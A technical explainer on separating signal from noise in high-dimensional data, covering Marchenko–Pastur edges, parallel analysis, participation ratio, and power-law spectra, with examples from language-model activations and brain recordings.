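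More data lowers the threshold. According to *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017), recovering a direction with extra variance s in d dimensions takes more than about d/s² examples. In 1,000 dimensions, recovering the hidden direction in the table takes more than 4,000 activations, and recovering one with only 10% more variance than the noise takes more than 100,000.

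An eigenvalue below the edge is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there. Dobriban shows that tests combining all the eigenvalues retain some power to detect directions too weak to produce an eigenvalue above the edge, especially when the noise variances are widely spread. The 2026 paper *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* applies the same split to a model's weights, but treats it as a diagnostic proxy and doesn't claim that everything below the edge is noise. This caution matters even more for activations, because a language model run deterministically has no measurement noise. A component below the edge may be real variation that the sample is too small to pick out.

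### Fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue

The noise edge is exact only in the limit. In a finite sample the largest noise eigenvalue lands slightly above or below it, and the deviation, suitably scaled, follows the *Tracy–Widom distribution*. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, quote the scale for Gaussian noise of variance 1:

n^(−1/2) · (1 + √(d/n)) · (n^(−1/2) + d^(−1/2))^(1/3)

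For 2,000 activations of 1,000 numbers each, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates on a scale of about 0.014, or half a percent of the noise spectrum's upper edge. A direction with a sample eigenvalue of 3.75 is nearly 60 times that distance above the edge.

The largest noise eigenvalue sometimes exceeds the edge, so a cut-off placed exactly there will occasionally accept a component from pure noise. Dobriban and Owen suggest requiring a singular value 5% above the predicted one. Eigenvalues are squared singular values, so this raises the cut-off from 2.91 to about 3.21, an increase of about 20 Tracy–Widom units. But a direction then needs a true variance of about 2.34, instead of 1.71, to pass the cut-off.

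### Parallel analysis

The Marchenko–Pastur formula needs a value for σ² and assumes that every coordinate has the same variance. *Parallel analysis* builds its null model from the data instead. Horn introduced it in 1965 with simulated Gaussian data. The popular version, by Buja and Eyuboglu, shuffles the real data:

1. Arrange the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and subtract each column's mean.
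2. Shuffle each column independently. Every coordinate keeps exactly the same values, but they no longer line up with the values of other coordinates.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffle, typically 19 times.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value in the real data exceeds all 19 shuffled ones. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

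If the coordinates are unrelated, the real table's top singular value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so the chance of wrongly keeping a component is one in 20.

For decades the case for parallel analysis was that it worked in practice. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that it keeps sufficiently large components under certain conditions, one of which is that the number of dimensions d is large relative to the sample size n. The proof does not cover the case where d/n shrinks to zero, and in simulations the method does not always work in that case. A dataset of millions of tokens from a layer a few thousand units wide is close to it. The heuristic explanation for the failures is that real directions add to the variance of the coordinates, and shuffling keeps that variance, so the method overestimates the noise and may hide weak components.

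Each real direction must also involve many coordinates. Shuffling a column doesn't change its variance, so a direction that lies on a single coordinate has the same variance after the shuffle and looks like noise. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 500 and the others about 1. The first comparison will usually fail and the procedure will stop, even if the second component is a strong pattern shared by hundreds of coordinates. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance solves this, but it also changes the spectrum that the reconstruction score depends on.

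A dominant direction that involves many coordinates causes the opposite problem, which Dobriban calls *shadowing*. If a layer had 97% of its variance along PC1, like the one Delisle and Tan measured in GPT-2, and PC1 were spread evenly over the coordinates, shuffling would turn all of that variance into apparent noise. The null would then have about 33 times the average content variance, so most real content directions would fail the test.

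Dobriban and Owen simulated two real factors, using a computed noise edge in place of repeated shuffles. The method found both until the stronger was about five times the weaker in strength, and then began to miss the weaker one. Their remedy, *deflation*, subtracts each accepted component and recomputes the edge. It found both factors in the simulations but was unstable on real data. For 1,043 people from 51 populations, they analysed 9,730 genetic variants on one chromosome:

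| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis by shuffling | 212 |
| Computed noise edge | 122 |
| Computed edge with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation, keeping only well-estimated components | 4 |

The third count is the largest possible, because every subtraction lowered the edge enough for the next component to be counted. Dobriban and Owen saw clear clusters by eye in at least the first eight components. All four methods are meant to separate signal from noise, so a report of "significant components" means little unless it names the method.

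### Noise that is not independent and identical

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) states that the Marchenko–Pastur law requires matrix entries to be independent and identically distributed, with a finite fourth moment. The paper fitted the law to the weights of a vision transformer. The fit was close in one layer, where 99.73% of the spectrum belonged to the bulk, and poor in another, where 73% did. Activations violate the law's conditions in several ways, each of which can make noise look like structure.

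**Unequal variances.** Suppose 1,000 coordinates are independent, 100 with variance 5 and 900 with variance 5/9, so the average variance is 1. With 2,000 activations, the upper edge of the standard Marchenko–Pastur law is still 2.91. But 100 sample eigenvalues lie between about 3.3 and 7.8, so using that edge as the cutoff would count all 100 as real directions, even though the high-variance coordinates do not vary together.

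A *generalised Marchenko–Pastur law* covers this case. It gives the spectrum that sampling would produce from a list of true variances, rather than from a single σ². Dobriban and Owen use it to compute their edge, with the variances of the individual coordinates as the list.

Tokens from one document share a topic, a style and much of their context. In an extreme case, 2,000 activations would be 200 independent noise vectors with ten copies of each. The correct c would then be 1,000/200 = 5, and the eigenvalues would reach 10.5, with more than 150 of them above the standard edge.

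Ordinary parallel analysis makes the same mistake, because shuffling values individually breaks up the ten copies and produces a null with 2,000 nearly independent rows. Shuffling in blocks keeps the copies together and gives the correct edge. With text, a researcher can treat each document as a block or sample one token per document.

Repetition also arises because documents draw on the same vocabulary. Seddik studied a model in which each sequence is a weighted average of token vectors from a fixed table. Random variation in the table adds to the variation from sampling sequences, which makes the bulk wider than the standard law predicts. Seddik simulated 1,000 sequences in 500 dimensions with a vocabulary of 800. For those sizes, his equations give an edge of about 4.7 times the noise scale, compared with 2.9 under the standard law. The excess disappears only when the vocabulary is far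 larger than the number of dimensions. Deeper layers mix in context, so their activations repeat less exactly than this model assumes.

When noise has heavy tails, a component can test as significant even though it describes a single token. If one of the 2,000 noise activations is ten times as long as the rest, it alone creates an eigenvalue of about 50. The component also passes parallel analysis, because shuffling scatters the long activation's values across other rows. This is a practical concern in language models because they produce massive activations.

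Extreme values can also hide structure by inflating the shuffled null. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated 2,000 samples of 200 variables with 12 real factors. Replacing Gaussian noise with a heavier-tailed distribution raised the top shuffled singular values, as did making one factor six times as strong as the other eleven. The heavier-tailed distribution had a finite fourth moment, so the law still applies as the matrix grows, but convergence can be slow.

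Jha replaces each value with its rank within its column and runs parallel analysis on the ranks, so that no outlier can dominate. The result counts shared patterns in the ranks but doesn't measure how much of the original variance those patterns hold, and FVE depends on that variance.

### Spectra the standard law does not fit

Some of the clearest failures come from genetics. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so the columns of a genetic table are correlated even when the people belong to one population. Dobriban's 2016 paper reviews two cases from other groups. In data from the International HapMap Project, the bulk still had a long right tail, and possibly several peaks, after the researchers removed the components that looked significant. Data from the Framingham Heart Study, covering 49,214 variants in 2,698 people, had a highly skewed spectrum with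 many tiny eigenvalues.

Dobriban's own example uses 757 recordings of one phoneme, each described by 256 numbers. An earlier analysis of 162 of the recordings found a good fit to the bulk, with 12 significant components. On the full set, Dobriban tried a range of values for the noise variance, and most fitted badly. The best value left 36 of the 256 eigenvalues outside the bulk, with no clear gap between signal and noise. One likely reason for the difference is that a larger sample narrows the predicted bulk and so exposes variation that the smaller sample had blurred.

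The spectrum may have no gap between signal and noise. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) models data whose underlying variances decrease as a power law. The bulk of the resulting spectrum also follows a power law, with a few outliers at the top, and measurement noise only cuts off the lower part. Drawing a Marchenko–Pastur edge through such a spectrum separates larger real directions from smaller real ones.

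The generalised law can fit where the standard law fails, but a close fit may be nearly automatic. Seddik applied it to GPT-2's token embeddings, a table of 50,257 vectors, each with 768 numbers, that the model looks up before its first layer. The predicted bulk closely matched the observed one, with roughly 10 to 30 outliers above it. Seddik reads this as a small amount of signal plus noise.

But Seddik estimated the covariance matrix for the prediction from the same table. With 65 times as many vectors as dimensions, c is only 0.015, and sampling barely changes the spectrum. The law therefore predicts almost the same spectrum it was given, whatever its shape. By contrast, equal-variance noise in a table of this size would have eigenvalues between 0.77 and 1.26 times σ², a prediction that the data could contradict. Seddik's fit supports describing the bulk as uneven, but does not show that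 the bulk is noise.

### The law applied to language-model activations

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to two practical tasks. The first is detecting hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported. The detector, EigenTrack, collects activations from several layers for the most recent tokens, typically 30, and computes the spectrum of that window. It then measures the spectrum's entropy, the leading eigenvalues' share of the total, the gaps between eigenvalues, and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur prediction. A small recurrent network processes these measurements over time and outputs a risk score.

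Ettori replaced half of the questions about a set of passages with unanswerable ones to induce hallucinations, and used a larger language model to judge the answers. Spectra stayed closer to the noise prediction during hallucinated answers than during factual ones. The detector was evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen factual one. On three Llama models, it scored 0.842, 0.861 and 0.894, compared with 0.820, 0.831 and 0.871 for the best competing methods.

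These scores are evidence that spectra carry information about hallucination, but not that hallucinated activations are noise. *EigenTrack* (2025), the paper that introduced the detector, states the Marchenko–Pastur law for independent rows or columns, and thirty consecutive tokens of one answer are far from independent. Even if the law's prediction is wrong, a classifier can use distance from it as a feature, provided that distance differs between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. The AUROC was also computed from all the measurements combined, so the contribution of the Marchenko–Pastur distance is unknown.

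Ettori also used the law to compress models. The method fits the law to one layer's activations on a small sample of task data, keeps only the directions above the edge, and retrains the smaller model to match the larger one's outputs before moving to the next layer. On average across three language tasks, this removed 80.9% of the parameters of BERT-base, an older Google language model, while accuracy rose by 1.8%. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, it removed 47.7% of the parameters, and accuracy rose by 0.7%.

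Ettori calls the retained directions causal, but the method selects them by variance alone. The retraining may also compensate for useful directions that the projection removed. The data came from the task on which the model was later scored, so the result shows only that the model could do without the discarded directions on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Testing whether they mattered for other text would require data that cover such text.

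The noise edge in this method also depends on how σ² is set. Ettori estimates it as a quantile of the observed eigenvalues and found the best balance of size and accuracy near the median. When the spectrum is uneven, this choice largely determines how many directions count as signal. With unlimited data, c goes to zero and the edge falls to σ², so setting σ² to the median counts half of all directions as signal. For a power law with α = 1 over 1,000 directions, the median rule keeps 500 directions and setting σ² to the mean eigenvalue keeps 133, even though there is no noise to remove.

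Zang, Chu and Kane (2021) recommend comparing eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution rather than keeping 70% of the variance or looking for an "elbow" in the plot. This comparison is less arbitrary when the noise is independent, but the noise in activations may not be.

### A narrow test set passes easily

Even a perfectly calibrated null model can only show which directions vary more than noise would. A direction can pass this test because the prompts differ in length or punctuation, even if it has no bearing on the property under study. Directions can also pass when the prompts are unrepresentative of ordinary text.

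Suppose again that there are 2,000 test activations of 1,000 numbers each. They vary along three directions with a variance of 3,000 each, and everything else is noise with a variance of 1. The top three sample eigenvalues are about 3,000, a thousand times the noise edge. Those directions hold 90% of the variance, so a method that stores three numbers per activation has an FVE of 90%. If the reference distribution varies equally along 100 directions, including these three, coverage is only 3%. Collecting more prompts of the same sort would lower the noise edge and make the three directions look even more significant, but coverage would stay at 3%. A stricter null model, such as a randomly initialised transformer, would not raise coverage either.

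The noise edge is more helpful for choosing k, the number of test components that enter the coverage formula. A rule that keeps 95% of the test variance would include about 245 noise components along with the three real ones. The noise components point in arbitrary directions, and m random directions in a d-dimensional space capture m/d of any reference distribution's variance on average. Including them would raise the apparent coverage from 3% to about 27%. Keeping only the components above the noise edge leaves the coverage at 3%.

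## Brain recordings when the task or stimulus is made simpler

A null model cannot explain why so few directions vary more than noise. A low participation ratio (PR) may reflect a limit of the system or a narrow set of inputs. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity, because an animal in an experiment usually repeats one simple task hundreds of times.

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed 20 experiments on macaques, rodents and insects. The recordings covered between 20 and 993 neurons, yet one to twelve dimensions held a large share of the variance. Gao and colleagues argue that for many tasks, recording more neurons would not reveal more dimensions, because the task itself limits how many there are.

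### Deriving the limit

Averaging each neuron's activity over many repeats of a movement gives one pattern of activity for each moment of the movement. If the centred patterns all have the same length, 1/PR is, as before, the average squared correlation over all pairs of patterns, including each pattern paired with itself. With one pattern for each of P separate stimuli, P of the P² pairs are self-pairs, which have a squared correlation of 1. The average is therefore at least 1/P, so PR is at most P.

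Movements are continuous, so patterns a few milliseconds apart are nearly identical and should not count as separate conditions. Let the correlation between two patterns a time t apart be exp(−t²/τ²). The number τ is the *correlation length*, roughly how long it takes for the activity to become something different. If the movement lasts for a time T much longer than τ, the average squared correlation is about

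(1/T) ∫ exp(−2t²/τ²) dt = √(π/2) · τ/T

which gives PR ≈ √(2/π) · T/τ, or about 0.8 T/τ. Intuitively, the activity needs a time of about τ before it can turn in a new direction.

The direction of a reach works the same way. It has a range of 2π radians and its own correlation length, Δ. If the correlations for time and angle multiply, so do the two PRs, and the product is what Gao and colleagues call the *neural task complexity*:

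task complexity = (2/π) · (T/τ) · (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

Real activity is less regular than this. The proof replaces the real table of correlations with a regular one, in steps that can only raise PR:

1. Replace each correlation with the average over all pairs that have the same separation in time and angle. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the sum of squared correlations falls or stays the same.
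2. Replace the table with a product of one function of time and one function of angle, chosen so that the sum of squares again cannot rise.
3. Set correlations between distant patterns to zero, such as those produced by a rhythm that returns to the same state.

The regular table's PR is the task complexity, so the real PR cannot be higher. It also cannot exceed the number of recorded neurons, M:

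PR ≤ min(M, task complexity)

If PR is close to M and far below the task complexity, the experimenter has recorded too few neurons. If PR is close to the task complexity and far below M, the task is too simple, and recording more neurons will not help. If PR is far below both, something in the circuit restricts the activity.

### Eight reaching directions

Gao and colleagues applied this to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching from a central point towards one of eight targets. They averaged about 150 to 220 trials for each direction and analysed 600 milliseconds around the start of the movement.

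| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation length in time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in angle (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured PR | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| PR as a share of task complexity | 68% | 53% |

For monkey H, the task complexity is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82) = 10.5. If unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, the participation ratio (PR) would stay below about 10 even if we recorded all of the roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex.

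Two tests supported this reading. PR hardly changed when Gao and colleagues discarded one third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's. But when they shortened the task by analysing segments of 100 to 600 milliseconds, PR fell and stayed close to the values predicted from T/τ. In a similar analysis across reach angles at fixed moments, PR followed 2π/Δ.

Gao and colleagues conclude that activity in motor cortex is as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. That is a little strong, because the measured PR is only 53% of the limit. The formula also slightly underestimates the limit when T is only four or five times τ. The exact integral for Gaussian correlations gives limits of about 11.4 and 9.5, which are 1.6 to 2.1 times the measured PRs, and that difference would have to come from the circuit. The task still accounts for most of the gap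 between 109 neurons and 7 dimensions.

A harder objection is that τ and Δ come from the recordings. A circuit that can only change slowly has a large τ, which lowers the "task" complexity and makes the task appear to limit the circuit. The limit therefore depends on both the range of the task and the smoothness of the brain's response, and the experimenter controls only the range.

PR can fall well below the limit, so the comparison is not circular. Gao and colleagues simulated a 400-unit network that passes activity along a chain and amplifies it at each step, so the last few steps hold most of the variance. Its task complexity was 102 and its PR was 40. For random smooth activity with no other structure, both were 26.

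Shortening the analysis window simplifies the data, but the monkeys still performed only one task. A stronger test would give them a richer task, such as reaching to any point on a sphere. Gao and colleagues predict a task complexity of about 25 for such reaches. However, they let both angles run through a full turn, which covers the sphere twice, so about 13 seems the better prediction.

### Gratings, natural scenes and noise

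Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, varied the stimulus. Primary visual cortex (V1) is an early stage of visual processing, where many neurons respond best to edges at a particular orientation. The simplest stimulus was a pattern of stripes, called a grating, that drifted in one of twelve directions 30 degrees apart.

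For each grating, Cowley and colleagues found the principal components that explained 90% of the variance in the averaged responses. They pooled the components from several gratings and counted how many were clearly different. Responses to two neighbouring gratings took up 1.62 times as many dimensions as responses to one. This ratio would have been 1 if the two sets of responses had shared all their dimensions and 2 if they had shared none.

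The count grew more slowly after the sixth grating. The seventh has the same orientation as the first but drifts in the opposite direction, and only 16 of the 183 neurons responded very differently to the two directions. The twelve gratings together therefore produced much less than twelve times the variety of responses that one produced.

The second experiment used three 30-second movies, one of a sequence of gratings, one of natural scenes and one of white noise. Each frame had 1,600 pixels. Explaining 90% of the variance in the pixels took 24 dimensions for the gratings, 64 for the natural scenes and 459 for the noise. The dimensionality of the neural responses was also lowest for the gratings and highest for the noise in both monkeys, with 61 neurons recorded in one and 81 in the other.

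The same neurons responded to all three movies, so differences between neurons cannot explain the order of the movies by dimensionality. The overall level of activity cannot explain it either, because the natural movie produced the highest firing rates but not the highest dimensionality. A standard model of V1 with 100 simulated neurons gave the same order, and in the model only the input changes between movies. The model's last stage, an exponential function, lowered the dimensionality considerably, which shows that dimensionality also depends on the system processing the input.

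The size of the differences is less reliable than their order. The noise movie had 19 times as many dimensions as the gratings movie, but responses recorded from 61 neurons can't have 459 dimensions. The largest number of response dimensions for any movie or combination of movies was 39 in one monkey and 52 in the other. Cowley and colleagues make no claim about absolute dimensionality, because it depends on their thresholds.

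The order also changed with the length of the recording. In one-second windows, responses to the natural movie had no more dimensions than responses to the gratings, because successive frames of a natural scene look alike. Shuffling the time points across the 30 seconds again gave the natural movie responses more dimensions than the grating responses. A long recording can contain fewer distinct conditions than a short one if its input changes more slowly.

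### Recordings of a million neurons

Experiments with a fixed stimulus may also miss activity the animal produces on its own. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) recorded from the sensory cortex of alert rats. The dimensionality of the activity grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and this growth was significantly steeper between trials than during the response to a stimulus.

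Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex. Dimensionality kept rising with the number of neurons and showed no upper limit. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour held half of the variance, but the dimensions that appeared as more neurons were included had no immediate link to behaviour.

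This result appears to conflict with the limit described by Gao and colleagues, beyond which extra neurons stop adding dimensions, partly because that limit applies to activity averaged over repeats of a task. Averaging removes anything that varies from one repeat to the next, such as attention. Activity that varies in this way is a plausible source of many of the dimensions that Manley and colleagues found.

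The measure matters too. Suppose sixteen directions share half of the variance equally, and K further directions share the other half. Then

PR = 1 / (1/64 + 1/(4K))

PR never exceeds 64, however large K is, whereas a count of reliable directions would keep growing with K. A method that captured only the sixteen behavioural directions would get a reconstruction score of 50% of variance explained, while missing nearly all of the directions.

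Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, make the same distinction. They say that measures which do not weight directions by variance, such as the one Manley and colleagues used, may behave differently from PR. Their own analysis starts from an exact formula for N neurons:

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the covariances between pairs of neurons, and v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, all divided by the average variance. As N grows, PR approaches 1/(m² + s²), so even weak correlations limit it. If m is near zero and s is 0.05, PR can't exceed 400.

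Dahmen and colleagues measured these quantities in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run while looking at a grey screen. Each session covered 125 to 520 neurons. They calculated that PR would level off by a few thousand neurons, at a value in the hundreds. They checked the method on imaging data from frontal cortex, where predictions from 275 neurons agreed well with PR measured in samples of up to 10,000. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that PR also levelled off when they sampled neurons at random from the whole zebrafish brain.

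A PR in the hundreds is far above the 5 to 7 found in the reaching data. The brain areas, species and methods all differ, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. But it is consistent with the view that a cortical area can produce more dimensions than the handful seen in a simple, averaged task.

### Random networks as a null model

Researchers have often taken low dimensionality in neural recordings as evidence that the brain's wiring is specially organised. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested this against a network with no special organisation. Each simulated neuron receives a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs plus a constant external input, and all the weights and inputs are random. When the weights are strong enough and the inputs are not too strong, the activity is chaotic and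 never settles. Each set of constant inputs represents one behavioural context, such as a stimulus or an internal state.

The theory for such networks originally assumed an infinitely long recording. Zhao and colleagues worked out what a recording of length T would show. For T well above the correlation time τ, and with PR as a count of directions, their result is

1/PR_T ≈ 1/PR_∞ + τ/T

It has the same form as the sampling bias of PR, with T/τ in place of the number of samples. In the cortex, τ is often around 100 milliseconds, and a reach lasts about a second, so T/τ is about 10. Two networks with long-run PRs of 50 and 200 would then have measured PRs of 8.3 and 9.5, a difference of about one dimension.

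Zhao and colleagues compared a random network of 800 neurons with the reaching data. For windows longer than the correlation time, the network could produce a PR as low as the measured one. For shorter windows, the network's PR did not match the data, which they attribute to details of single neurons that the model leaves out. They advise caution about the match because the theory is least reliable for strong inputs close to the point where chaos disappears.

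Over the relevant window lengths, the model's possible PR values span only about three dimensions, and even independent neurons would give nearly the same result. Because almost any network would have matched the recordings, PR from short recordings can't distinguish random wiring from structured wiring, and the match does not show that motor cortex is wired at random.

Zhao and colleagues propose reporting PR for several window lengths, together with the correlation time. They also calculate what a random network predicts for four further measurements:

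- **PR of the fluctuations against input strength.** As the external input grows, the long-run PR first rises by up to about 50% and then falls. An experimenter could detect this rise and fall more easily than an absolute value.
- **Similarity of average activity in two contexts.** The cosine between the two averages stays close to the similarity of the inputs. It mostly tests assumptions about single neurons, so it is a weak probe of wiring.
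- **Similarity of the fluctuations in two contexts.** This compares the directions of the two covariance matrices, using the formula for centred kernel alignment. It can fall a long way even when the inputs have a correlation of 0.95, and it depends on how neurons interact.
- **PR of average activity against the number of contexts.** It should grow in a predictable way as the experimenter adds contexts.

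They had data for the last of these, from published recordings in prefrontal cortex, and the random network again came close. That comparison depends on counting each block of the task as two contexts. Also, dimensionality in the recordings was measured by the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variance, instead of by PR.

Other measurements have distinguished brain activity from the activity of random networks. Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalue spectrum of zebrafish activity keeps nearly the same shape when they analyse only a random subset of neurons, and a randomly connected network did not reproduce this. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) examined how the dimensionality of shared activity changes with the number of neurons and trials. Recordings from visual cortex behaved more like a simulated network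 with clustered connections than like one without them.

PR can still indicate how strong the recurrent connections are. Dahmen and colleagues derive PR/N = (1 − R²)² for large networks, where R measures the overall strength of those connections and the network becomes unstable at R = 1. At R = 0.9, PR is only 3.6% of the number of neurons. Strong connections can therefore produce low dimensionality relative to network size without any special arrangement of them, provided the recording is long enough for PR to reflect the network.

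### Prompts in the place of task conditions

None of these studies tested a language model, so their findings apply to one only by analogy. Prompts correspond to task conditions, and the units of a layer correspond to neurons. A researcher can read every unit in a layer, so a low PR for a prompt set usually can't be explained by recording too few units. Either the prompts are too similar or the model uses few directions.

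Task complexity suggests a way to count prompts that vary along a continuous scale. If 100 prompts mention temperatures from 1 to 100 degrees, and the correlation between their activations follows the Gaussian curve with a correlation length of 20 degrees, the formula gives a limit of about 0.8 × 100/20 = 4 directions. Adding half-degrees would double the number of prompts but not change the limit.

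The test of Cowley and colleagues also applies directly to language models, by keeping the model fixed and changing the kind of input. If adding source code, dialogue and other languages to a set of English sentences raises PR, the sentences were the limit. If PR stays level as more kinds of text are added, a limit within the model becomes more likely. PR should again be computed on the content variance.

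This works only if there are many kinds. For n independent contexts, the random-network calculation gives 1/PR_n = 1/PR_∞ + 1/n. With 20 unrelated templates, a layer with a true PR of 50 would have a measured PR of about 14, and one with a true PR of 500 would have a measured PR of about 19. Adding more variants of each template would hardly help to separate the two layers.

Tokens from a single passage are like the frames in one second of the natural movie, and drawing tokens from many documents is like shuffling the movie.

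The analogy is weakest where the theory relies on smoothness. Times and reach angles have a natural order, and neural activity changes gradually along it. Most prompts have no such order, and replacing one word with "not" may change an activation more than rewriting the rest of the sentence. A researcher therefore can't work out a prompt set's task complexity from its design and has to measure how similar the activations are.

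## Power-law spectra in visual cortex and trained networks

The participation ratio depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues. By recording thousands of neurons responding to thousands of images, neuroscientists were able to measure much smaller eigenvalues too, and found that variance falls roughly as a power law with exponent α. Machine-learning researchers have since estimated α for trained networks. The brain experiments also directly tested how α changes when the inputs are simpler.

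### Separating responses from noise

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image. An ordinary spectrum combines the variance from this noise with the variance from the images. Suppose the image variance falls as 1/n, where n is the rank, and noise adds 0.01 to every direction. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the image variance falls tenfold, but the total falls only from 0.020 to 0.011, which looks like a slope of 0.26 instead of 1. Even pure noise has a sloping spectrum, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. Bonner Lab's tutorial *Dealing with noisy data* illustrates this.

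Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed every image twice and used *cross-validated PCA* (cvPCA):

1. Find the principal components of the responses to the first showing.
2. Project the responses from both showings onto each component, which gives two numbers per image.
3. Multiply the two numbers and average the products over all images.

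The noise in the second showing is independent of the first response and of the component, so it averages out of the product. The average is therefore approximately the variance that the images caused along that component. If a component reflects only noise, its average is near zero and can be negative.

A deterministic language model has no noise between repeats, so cvPCA would return the same spectrum as ordinary PCA. Repeating the images also doesn't correct for the choice of images, because both showings use the same ones.

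### The 1/n law and the smoothness bound

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images. The variance of the nth principal component of the responses was roughly proportional to 1/n, with a fitted exponent α of 1.04.

Stringer and colleagues tested whether the 1/n law in visual cortex simply comes from natural images, which have power-law spectra of their own. They whitened the images, which removes the power law from the pixels, and the neurons' responses still followed the 1/n law.

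Their explanation is that a slower decay would make the responses unsmooth, so that tiny changes to an image could dominate the activity. For stimuli that vary along d dimensions, smoothness requires

α > 1 + 2/d

The reason is easiest to see when one angle describes the stimuli. If a component of the response has variance λₖ and oscillates k times as the angle goes round the circle, it contributes an amount proportional to k²λₖ to the average squared rate of change. If λₖ falls as k^(−α), the sum of k^(2−α) over all k is finite only when α is above 3. With d angles, about k^d patterns oscillate k times or fewer, so the nth component oscillates about n^(1/d) times. The sum of n^(2/d − α) over all n is then finite only when α exceeds 1 + 2/d. Pairing the variances with the frequencies in any other order would make the sum larger.

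Natural images vary in so many ways that 2/d is nearly zero and the bound is close to 1. The measured slope was just above this bound, which Stringer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the code has as many dimensions as smoothness allows.

The bound concerns an infinite tail, so no finite recording can violate it. The earlier ring with 100 equal coordinates has a flat spectrum but is smooth, because its frequencies stop at 50. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, also dispute that smoothness is necessary. They prove that a large population can carry information well even when its representation is not smooth, and derive the 1/n law from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency.

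### Simpler stimuli give a steeper spectrum

The theory predicts a larger α for stimuli with fewer dimensions. The bound is 1.25 for eight dimensions, 1.5 for four and 3 for one. Stringer and colleagues tested the prediction with low-dimensional stimuli and found that the spectrum became steeper.

This control matters more for test data than the 1/n law does, because the brain area stayed the same and only the stimuli changed. A steep spectrum can therefore come from the experimenter's choice of inputs. With 1,000 directions and α = 1, the first ten components explain 39% of the variance. With α = 3, they explain 99.6%, and PC1 alone explains 83%. A very simple method can therefore get a nearly perfect reconstruction score on a test set that varies in one smooth way.

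The number of images matters as well as their variety. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* points out that the linear dimension of the responses grew with the size of the stimulus set, from about 30 for 32 natural images or 32 gratings to about 1,000 for the 2,800 images. Responses to 32 stimuli can vary along at most 31 dimensions.

Like the task-complexity limit, the bound applies to prompts only if they differ in a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, and the activations change smoothly with that quantity.

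### A break near the tenth component

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) describes a flaw in cross-validated PCA (cvPCA). Its components come from a single presentation of the stimuli, so they are the directions of greatest signal plus noise variance. The second presentation removes the noise from the variance estimates but does not correct the directions.

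Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one axis and none along another, while strong noise runs diagonally between them. The principal components will lie close to the two diagonals, and each will capture half of the signal variance. cvPCA then gives two variances of about 2 instead of 4 and 0, so the estimated spectrum is too flat.

Pospisil and Pillow avoid estimating directions at all. Their method, MEME, estimates the *moments* of the spectrum, which are the sums of the eigenvalues raised to the powers 1, 2, 3 and so on:

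1. For one image, multiply the response vector from one showing by the response vector from the other to form a table with a row and a column for every neuron. The noise is independent between showings, so the expected table is the signal covariance matrix.
2. Choose p different images and multiply their p tables together. The sum of the diagonal of the product has an expected value of λ₁^p + λ₂^p + …
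3. Average over many choices of images, and repeat for about ten values of p.
4. Find the power law, or other chosen curve, whose moments best match the estimates, giving less weight to the unreliable ones.

Using different images in each product serves the same purpose as leaving out self-pairs in Chun and colleagues' correction.

Pospisil and Pillow compared the methods on simulated recordings that had a known power law, with signal and noise modelled on the seven original recordings. cvPCA consistently underestimated α, and the error was larger when the signal and noise directions were unrelated. MEME estimated α accurately.

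A *broken power law* fitted the moments of the real recordings well, but no single power law did. The slope was about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. The average slope from cvPCA had been 1.01. The original fit used only ranks 11 to 500, so it could not have revealed a break after the tenth component.

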